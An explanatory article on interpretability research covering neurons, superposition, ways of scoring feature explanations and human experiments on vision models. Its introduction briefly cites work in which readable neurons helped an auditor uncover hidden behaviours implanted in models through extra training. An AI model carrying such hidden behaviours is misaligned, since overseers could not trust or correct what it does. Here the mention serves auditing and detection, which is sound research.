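# Explainable features in neural networks: how they are measured and how researchers try to get more of them

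## Neurons, features and why some are hard to explain

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Engineers choose the network's overall shape and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network computes between input and output. Much of this research breaks the activity inside a network into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a picture or a mention of one particular politician in a text. Roughly speaking, a feature is explainable when a person can describe it briefly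 and accurately.

People want many such features for practical and scientific reasons. An auditor who can read a model's internals may find unwanted behaviour that ordinary testing misses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that readable neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through extra training. People can also learn something new from features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1, describes neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. This contrast is a clue to the edges of objects that the researchers had not thought of in advance.

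To get more explainable features, researchers need a method that produces candidate features and a test of whether each one is explainable. Without the test, anyone could label every candidate and claim that all of them are explainable.

### Neurons, layers and the transformer

A neuron is a small calculation that takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a single number, called the neuron's activation on that input. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 has an activation of 4 on the inputs (3, 1). On the inputs (1, 3), the total is −2, so the activation is 0. A neuron "fires" when its activation is well away from zero.

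Neurons come in layers. The neurons of one layer work side by side, and their activations are the raw material for the next layer.

Most current language models are transformers, which have a little more structure. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers. That vector runs through the whole model from bottom to top, and researchers call it the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Between them sit the MLP blocks (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron"), which work on each token separately. If $h$ is the stream's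 vector at some token, a standard MLP block adds to it

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The inner part, $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$, is a list of activations, one for each hidden unit of the block. These hidden units are what people mean by "the neurons" of a language model. The outer part turns the activations back into a vector of the stream's size. Each neuron has its own column of $W_2$, and its contribution to the stream is always that one fixed vector multiplied by its current activation. So there are two things to ask about any neuron: what makes it fire, and what it writes when it does.

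Models have many neurons to explain. The residual stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a variant of the MLP block called SwiGLU. A neuron in this variant computes two weighted sums instead of one, passes one of them through the nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. The activation is still a single number, but it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues therefore look at both extremes in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), and some researchers call them the neuron's two "poles".

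### Directions in activation space

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and on some input their activations are 2, 0 and 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A real layer's activation space has thousands of axes.

A direction in that space assigns a fixed number to each neuron, for instance 0.6 to the first, 0.8 to the third and 0 to the rest. To measure how strongly the direction is present, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its assigned number and adds the results. If the first neuron's activation is 2 and the third's is 1, this sum, called the dot product, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is the special case in which that neuron is assigned 1 and all others 0.

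Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in this sense, sometimes to single neurons and sometimes to mixtures of them. There is good reason to expect this, because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a dot product, so it can detect a feature stored along a direction in a single step. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". However, Barez and colleagues list cases in which a network stores something along a curve or across several interacting subspaces, and they treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

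Whether a single axis is worth studying depends on the part of the network. In an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes different from all other directions, so a single neuron might mean something. The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate its whole coordinate system, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason for "dimension 17 of the stream" to mean anything.

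### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with several

A monosemantic neuron, such as a curve detector in InceptionV1, responds to one kind of thing. Olah and colleagues found that the photographs that strongly activate a curve detector contain curves at the expected angle. As they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the same network, for example, fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Such neurons are hard to interpret alone and much harder to interpret in combination. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, too many to consider one by one.

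Whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic depends partly on what counts as one concept. A neuron that fires for ferries and canoes, for example, is monosemantic only if "boat" counts as one concept. Tigges and colleagues make this point in general terms, and add that responses that seem unrelated may turn out to have something in common once we know what the network uses them for. They also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

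### The superposition hypothesis

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the most influential explanation of why training produces such neurons. Its superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions that are all at right angles to one another, so a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But the number of directions that can be *nearly* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with $n$, so a network can store far more features than it has neurons if the features overlap slightly. Most features are then spread over several neurons, and most neurons take part in several features. The features that share a neuron need not have related meanings, so a single neuron can fire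 for a jumble of unrelated things, as polysemantic neurons do.

The drawback is interference. When one feature is active, others that overlap with it look slightly active too. Whether the overlap is still worthwhile depends on how often features are active together, as a very small example can show.

### Three features in two dimensions

Take a space with two dimensions and three features, A, B and C. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, so spread them out evenly, 120 degrees apart:

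- A points along (1, 0)
- B points along (−0.5, 0.87)
- C points along (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. A set of active features is stored as the sum of their directions. Each feature is read back by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction and setting negative values to zero, as ReLU does.

| Active features | Stored point | Readings for A, B, C | After cutting negatives to zero |
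|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the overlap makes B and C read −0.5, but the cut removes both errors and A is recovered exactly. The same holds for B alone or C alone. When A and B are active together, each lowers the other's reading, so both read 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out and all read 0.

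The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and discard C. Suppose each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. Discarding C then gives an average squared error, summed over the three features, of 0.01, because C is wrong every time it occurs. Overlapping the features gives about 0.00015, some 66 times less, because errors occur only on the rare inputs where features coincide. If each feature is active half the time, overlapping is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5 for discarding C. Overlap therefore works well only when features are rarely active together, which is plausible for much of language, where most possible subjects are absent from most sentences.

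The example also shows where polysemantic neurons would come from. If the two axes of the plane are neurons, the horizontal one has an activation of 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is, so it responds to all three features. The vertical one responds to B and C with opposite signs. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic, even though each of the three directions represents a single feature.

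Nobody has to arrange the directions by hand, because training finds such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it, using the formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$. Here the columns of $W$ are the features' directions and $b$ is a list of biases. They made up the data themselves, so they could set how often each feature was zero. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the results ran as follows:

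- When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.
- When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, the members of a pair pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and their dot product is about +0.31, so setting negative values to zero isn't enough to remove the interference between them. The trained networks also had a slightly negative bias, which pushes small positive errors below zero, and somewhat larger weights to make up for what the bias subtracts. The same network without the ReLU never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions, because it can't remove the errors.

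### A hypothesis in dispute

These experiments show that superposition can happen in a neural network, but the networks were tiny and the experimenters had built the features into the data. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so finding them does not show that a network uses it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, but both neurons respond to both features because the features don't line up with the axes. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others, in which the network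 represents features nonlinearly or has no separate features at all. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The sharpest challenge is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay labelled a "working hypothesis". The essay argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the classic image-network examples, which Cammarata had helped to publish. If superposition is the main cause of polysemantic neurons, researchers have to untangle a network's activity before they can read it, usually by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder. If it isn't, they may be able to read many of the neurons directly.

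## What it means for a feature to be explainable

Whether researchers untangle a network's activity or read its neurons directly, they end up with a list of candidate features and the claim that many of them are explainable. That claim can mean several things:

- A person who sees examples of the feature firing can name it.
- The name predicts when the feature fires.
- The name is short.
- Different people give the same name.
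- The name also fits what the feature does to the network's output.

Features often have some of these properties without the others. For instance, it is easy to name a feature and be wrong about when it fires. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT whose strongest activations, in one collection of sentences, suggested song titles. On sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron's strongest activations had nothing to do with song titles. People who had seen only the first collection might well have agreed on the name, so agreement doesn't prove that a name is right. This neuron was not unusual, since the neurons in this research showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

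A description that predicts exactly when a feature fires might be too long to keep in mind, such as a list of 500 phrases. A feature can also have more than one short, accurate description. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of the Eiffel Tower, in texts that hardly mention anything else in Paris. "The Eiffel Tower" and "Paris landmarks" then predict its firing about equally well, and two people may reasonably choose different descriptions.

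What makes a feature fire is also separate from its effect on the model's output. A neuron that fires on opening brackets might make a closing bracket more likely, or it might do almost nothing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) distinguishes input-based explanations, which describe when a unit fires, from output-based ones, and notes that most existing explanations are input-based. Input-based explanations can be poor guides to a feature's effects. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) cites two earlier studies that found some interpretable features less effective than others for steering, which means changing a model's output by setting a feature's activation by hand.

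A name can also fit a feature's effect but mean nothing to people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma, a small language model, an invented word that made it answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack", which English speakers wouldn't normally take to mean "brief". Yet adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also shortened the answers of Gemini, a larger model.

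### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Leo Gao gave a more exact standard in a forum thread, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Bushnaq had complained that a language model gets much worse when researchers replace its activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of them. Gao agreed, but replied that reconstruction is only one of two goals for an SAE, the other being explainability. Gao defined explainability as whether people can find necessary and sufficient explanations for when individual latents fire. (A latent is one entry in the dictionary that an SAE learns, and so a candidate feature.) *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition and adds that the explanations should be simple.

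An explanation is necessary if the feature fires only where the explanation applies, and sufficient if the feature fires everywhere the explanation applies. Real explanations meet these conditions only to a degree. Recall measures necessity as the share of the feature's firings that occur where the explanation applies. Precision measures sufficiency as the share of places where the explanation applies in which the feature fires.

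Take an invented feature that fires on 100 tokens in some body of text, and three explanations of it:

| Explanation | Tokens it picks | Feature fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word *coffee*" | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| "Drinks" | 300 | 95 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| "Hot drinks" | 110 | 90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

"The word *coffee*" is almost always right when it applies, but it misses 62 of the 100 firings. "Drinks" misses only five but produces 205 false alarms. Precision and recall are each easy to raise alone, since "any token at all" has a recall of 1 and a verbatim quotation of one firing passage usually has a precision of 1. One way to combine them is intersection over union, which is the number of tokens that match the explanation and on which the feature fires, divided by the number for which at least one of these is true. The scores are 0.37 for "the word *coffee*",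 0.31 for "drinks" and 0.75 for "hot drinks".

Suppose a researcher looks only at the feature's 20 strongest activations, and all 20 are on the word "coffee". On those tokens, "the word *coffee*" has a recall of 1, because the 62 firings it misses are weaker and fall outside the top 20. "Drinks" also has a recall of 1, and the researcher doesn't see its false alarms because the sample includes no tokens where the feature doesn't fire. Researchers commonly check explanations this way. Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking people whether an explanation fits the most strongly activating inputs measures only recall, and only on those inputs.

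Adding some random tokens may not help much. If the text is a million tokens long, the explanation "drinks" is wrong about roughly one in 4,900 of the tokens on which the feature doesn't fire. A random sample of 100 such tokens will probably contain none of these errors, so "drinks" will look perfect.

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two checks on scoring methods. They took the correct concept for a unit and either deleted half of its labels at random, to imitate a name that is too narrow, or added extra labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound method should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 methods they tested passed, including intersection over union. Methods based on the strongest activations plus a random sample failed.

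A real example of the problem is the "don't stop" latent, which fires at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues point out that an explanation covering every "stop" is too broad but still gets a high score from an earlier automated method, which depends mostly on recall. The research group EleutherAI describes the opposite mistake, an explanation that mentions only "don't" and so misses the other phrases.

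Gao and colleagues expect overly broad explanations to become a worse problem as dictionaries grow and latents become rarer and more specific. With the same number of false positives, an explanation is less precise for a rarer feature. Suppose that, in a text of a million tokens, an explanation matches every token where a feature fires and 1,000 where it doesn't. Its precision is 0.91 if the feature fires 10,000 times, but only 0.09 if it fires 100 times.

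Measuring precision properly requires a great many tokens to find the false alarms, so Gao and colleagues replaced English explanations with a substitute that takes less compute. Their program takes a passage that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and tests which of the remaining tokens it can replace with a blank. This produces a set of short phrases with gaps. The phrases had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one latent, and 0.06 and 0.05 for another. A low score may reflect the limits of phrase lists, because a latent that responds to a clear idea would still score badly if the idea could be expressed in many ways.

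Sometimes an explanation fails because of the feature itself, and rewording the explanation will not help. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 firing examples for each of about 2,000 latents and had a language model write ten similar passages per latent, without showing it any explanation. They called the fraction of new passages that fired the latent its sensitivity, which corresponds to the precision that an ideal explanation would have. Of the 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

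The language model may have written poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues showed people some of the passages that had failed to fire their latent, mixed with real firing examples and unrelated texts. The raters called 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the latent's firing examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. So the problem is real, although it affected only about 6% of the high-scoring latents. The researchers had also excluded rare latents and those that didn't fire reliably on shortened passages, which may have left them with simpler ones.

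Precision and recall are also limited, because they measure only whether a latent fires, not how strongly. If a latent fires on almost every token, "any token" is a short explanation with excellent precision and recall, but it doesn't explain why the activation is 0.2 in one place and 9 in another. Gao and colleagues found this problem in small dictionaries where many latents were active at once, and proposed a measure that accounts for activation strength but requires more computation.

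### Explanations as compression

Brevity is the hardest of the five properties to pin down. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure it in bits. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend, who doesn't need them exactly. The sender lists which latents are active and how strongly, and the friend uses a copy of the dictionary to rebuild the activations. Among dictionaries that rebuild them equally well, the best one needs the fewest bits. If $D$ is the number of latents in the dictionary, $L_0$ the number active on a token, and $B$ the number of bits for each activation, the cost per token is at most about

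$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The logarithm is the cost of saying *which* latent is active. For an SAE trained on the small language model GPT-2, with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per activation, the formula gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. (The comparison flatters the SAE a little, because its reconstruction loses some information.)

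The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry is active at a time, but identifying it takes about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a total of 13,993 bits, which is 7 times 1,999, but their formula adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006. The ordinary SAE needs the fewest bits of the three whichever total is used.

Precision and recall are calculated for one explanation at a time, so an entry that stands for one memorised text would score perfectly on both. Counting bits penalises such entries and favours parts that many inputs share. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. The entries in the dictionary that needed the fewest bits looked like pen strokes. Larger dictionaries with fewer active entries contained near-copies of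 whole digits, and smaller ones contained fragments that were harder to interpret.

However, people can't always understand a short code. A zip file is much shorter than the text inside it, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, called "independent additivity". A person must be able to understand each feature separately and then understand several active features by combining their explanations, as with "big", "blue" and "ball". Without this property, the person would have to learn how the features interact, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs.

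Even with this requirement, the measure counts the bits needed to send activations and leaves out the step of describing a latent in words, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. A dictionary could be very economical and still contain many entries that nobody can name. The length of a name also depends on the language, since a new word such as "doomscrolling" can replace a whole sentence.

### What counts as one thing

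Saying that a feature stands for one thing requires a way to decide what counts as one thing, and counting bits provides one that doesn't depend on taste. Suppose that 10% of images contain red objects and 10% contain triangles. A dictionary of features could have two entries, "red" and "triangle", or three: "red but not a triangle", "a triangle but not red" and "red triangle". If colour and shape are independent, 1% of the images contain a red triangle. By the method of Ayonrinde and colleagues, recording which entries are active then takes 0.94 bits per image with two entries and 0.95 with three, so the two-entry dictionary is slightly better. If 8% of the images contain red triangles, two entries still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.69, so "red triangle" should have its own entry. What counts as one thing therefore depends on the data, and people familiar with different data may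 divide the world into different features.

The network may also use more than one set of features. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals using 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model look up facts about elephants and respond to the elephant direction, while others respond to the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. If researchers describe the model with a list of animals, the elephant facts look simple, but anything that depends on size is connected to every animal on the list. If they use a list of attributes, anything that depends on size looks simple, but the elephant facts are connected to many attributes.

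A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and an elephant is just a bundle of them. Bushnaq answered that parts of the model still respond to that particular bundle, and that those parts would be very hard to understand without treating the bundle as a feature. This is a thought experiment, and how often real models work this way is an open question. If they do, "elephant" and "large" can both be good explanations even though no single list of features can include both.

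Making features easier to name can make them less accurate as descriptions of the network. A comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* raises this concern about latents that fire very often and look meaningless. These latents might be the axes of a multidimensional feature, in which case splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving further from the features the model uses.

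### Features that people have no word for

A network may also represent concepts that people have never thought of. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for such concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. The paper defines a concept as a direction in the network's activation space that is more strongly present along the line of play AlphaZero prefers than along worse alternatives.

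The researchers filtered the candidate concepts twice. They first kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Four world-class grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts without being told what they were. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

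| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. One of the successes involved provoking a small weakness near the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer account of the study, also describes a failure with the concept of playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another afterwards.

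The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They concede that the lessons may only have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves. They could rule out a general effect of this kind for the weaker version of AlphaZero, because it learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

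Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying. They roughly describe one as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board, which would do little to help a player find the right move. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

If people can learn to recognize a feature but can't describe it, it seems better to call it learnable and to keep "explainable" for features with a description that other people can read and check. Someone who could reliably tell when such a feature fires would know everything that a necessary and sufficient explanation provides, and tests can measure this skill by asking people to pick out examples where the feature fires. The chess study didn't measure it, because the players had to find a move and never had to say whether a concept was present. But even someone with this skill could teach it to others only through examples,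 and an auditor can't take a lesson in each of a million features.

Coining a new word might make a learnable feature explainable. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin words for machine concepts, choosing concepts broad enough to come up often and narrow enough to be informative. They also think familiar words mislead. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron", whose activation matched the tone of a text reasonably well. A new word would have made it clearer that the neuron's concept probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

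Hewitt and colleagues say that new words are useful even though combining existing words may be enough to describe any concept. The longer description could be too cumbersome to use, as if we had to define "house" every time we mentioned one. They also admit that having a word for something is not the same as understanding it. Once a feature has a name, somebody still has to supply the definition or the examples that let other people predict when the feature fires.

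The Gemma experiments that turned up "lack" show that a model can use a word much better than it can define it. Hewitt and colleagues taught the model a new word for each of seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, by training only the vectors for the new words. On average, putting the word in a prompt moved the answers 92% of the way from the model's usual behaviour to that of the training examples. Replacing the word with the model's own description of it moved them 83% of the way. But for answers stuffed with the word "like", the new word moved them 103% of the way and the description only 32%. People already had names for all seven kinds of answer, so these results don't show whether a coined word would help people with a concept that is new to them.

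## Testing features on people

The simplest way to find out whether people understand a feature is to ask them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at pictures of what features in an image network respond to, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether each feature was interpretable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) also reports human ratings of features in a language model. But these ratings are impressions, so they can't be marked right or wrong.

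Other researchers give people tasks that have a right answer. They show people examples of a feature firing, then ask them to make a prediction about a new image. People can pass without putting the feature into words, so these tests also cover features that are learnable but hard to describe. The tests don't need a predefined list of concepts, unlike Network Dissection, which matches neurons to labelled concepts.

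### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the test that most later work builds on. They used InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors, which is also known as GoogLeNet. In networks of this type, copies of the same neuron look at different parts of the image. Researchers call the set of copies a channel and usually study its average activation. ("Unit" below means either a channel or a single neuron.)

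A trial goes like this:

1. On one side of the screen are nine images that activate the unit strongly, and on the other side nine that activate it least.
2. In the middle are two new photographs, one from each extreme.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the unit strongly, and gives their confidence on a three-point scale.
4. The screen shows the right answer.

Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice, because "don't know" isn't an option. Pure guessing gives 50%.

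Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthetic images help people understand a unit. A program makes such an image by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation as far as possible. In theory, the result contains only what the unit responds to. Participants were right 82% of the time when they saw synthetic examples and 92% of the time when they saw ordinary photographs. With no examples, they did little better than chance. Results did not differ significantly between people with and without experience of such networks, or between randomly chosen units and units picked for being easy to interpret.

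A person can pass this test with a slightly wrong idea of what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will mostly show birds, so someone who thinks it responds to birds will usually pick the right photograph. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes a variant that could distinguish "feathers" from "birds". Participants see two copies of a photograph, each with a patch covering a different place, and say which patch changes the unit's activation less. Someone who thinks the unit responds to birds has no reason to expect that covering the wing will change the activation more than covering the beak.

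### Nine models and no effect of scale

In 2023, researchers had some reason to hope that bigger networks would be easier to interpret. Having more neurons reduces a network's need to store features in superposition, and models trained on more data had begun to make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine image networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. The team picked 84 random units from each model, had 30 people judge each unit, and kept the 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks.

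When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80% on every model, and no model beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then. The models are small by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it showed that larger networks don't automatically have more explainable units.

These scores depend on how extreme the test photographs are. The two photographs in the original test came from the ends of the unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell steeply for the two models they retested. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. The units that people found easiest in the original test were not reliably the easiest in the harder one. So a score of 80% or 90% on the original test means only that people can recognize what activates a unit *most*.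 Explanations checked only on the strongest activations have the same limitation.

### Passing by elimination

Participants in a forced-choice test also see the images that activate the unit least, and these can reveal the answer. If several of these images show corn and one of the two test photographs does too, the other photograph must be the right answer, and a participant can choose it without knowing what the unit responds to. Three of Borowski's participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions.

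In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do on the test without informative examples. They reran it on two of the nine models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range (rank 25,000 out of 50,000). Those images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so anyone relying on them should score 50%. People scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

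The inflation differs between models, so raw scores aren't comparable. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting each model's baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. Barez and colleagues recommend the same kind of subtraction in general, defining an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it.

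The reversal depends on the correction method, though. Suppose that people either understand a unit or fall back on elimination, with the success rate that the control found. Then a score of 83% with a baseline of 60.0% means that they understood the unit in 57.5% of trials, and 80% with a baseline of 53.6% means 56.9%, which is effectively a tie. The safer conclusion is that we can learn very little from a three-point gap between two models, because their elimination baselines differ by more than that.

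An untrained network is another useful baseline because it has learned no features. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a forced-choice experiment that includes one. Participants match a group of 24 images to one of two other groups, and the correct one comes from the same end of the unit's range as the first group. The experiment also tests whether people can recognize the low end of the range, which makes sense for units where both ends are meaningful.

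### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They also tested SAE latents instead of single neurons, training an SAE on the activations of a late layer in each of six image models. For each model, they selected the three latents that mattered most to its classification of each of 559 varied photographs. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different latents per model, and nearly 6,000 in all.

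In both tasks, participants see a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the latent, and heatmaps showing where the latent fires in each photograph. In the *localizability* task, they get a new photograph and click where they think the latent fires. In the *semanticity* task, they write a short description and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the checks.

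To score a click, they compare it with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. If a latent fires in one small area, $p_\mu$, the share of pixels cooler than average, might be 0.8. A click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the pixels then scores 0.75, and a click on one hotter than 40% scores 0.25.

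Calling 0.5 "chance" is a convention. Random clicking scores about $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.5 when half the pixels are cooler than average but only 0.35 in the example. It therefore scores worst on latents that fire in small areas. Real guessers probably click on the main object instead, which will often be right. Colin and colleagues report no control in which people clicked without informative examples, so we don't know how much this raises scores.

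Written descriptions are harder to mark, and the researchers used two measures. *Plausibility* is how well a description fits the parts of the nine photographs where the latent fires most. They calculated this fit with a version of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts as vectors in the same space. Descriptions paired with the wrong latent's pictures have an average plausibility of 0.19. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent are, as scored by a language model.

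The table gives each model's results, with localizability multiplied by 100. The two ViT models had supervised training, which means they learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All the models except ViT-S are about the same size.

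| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Such different tasks gave similar results, which is reassuring.

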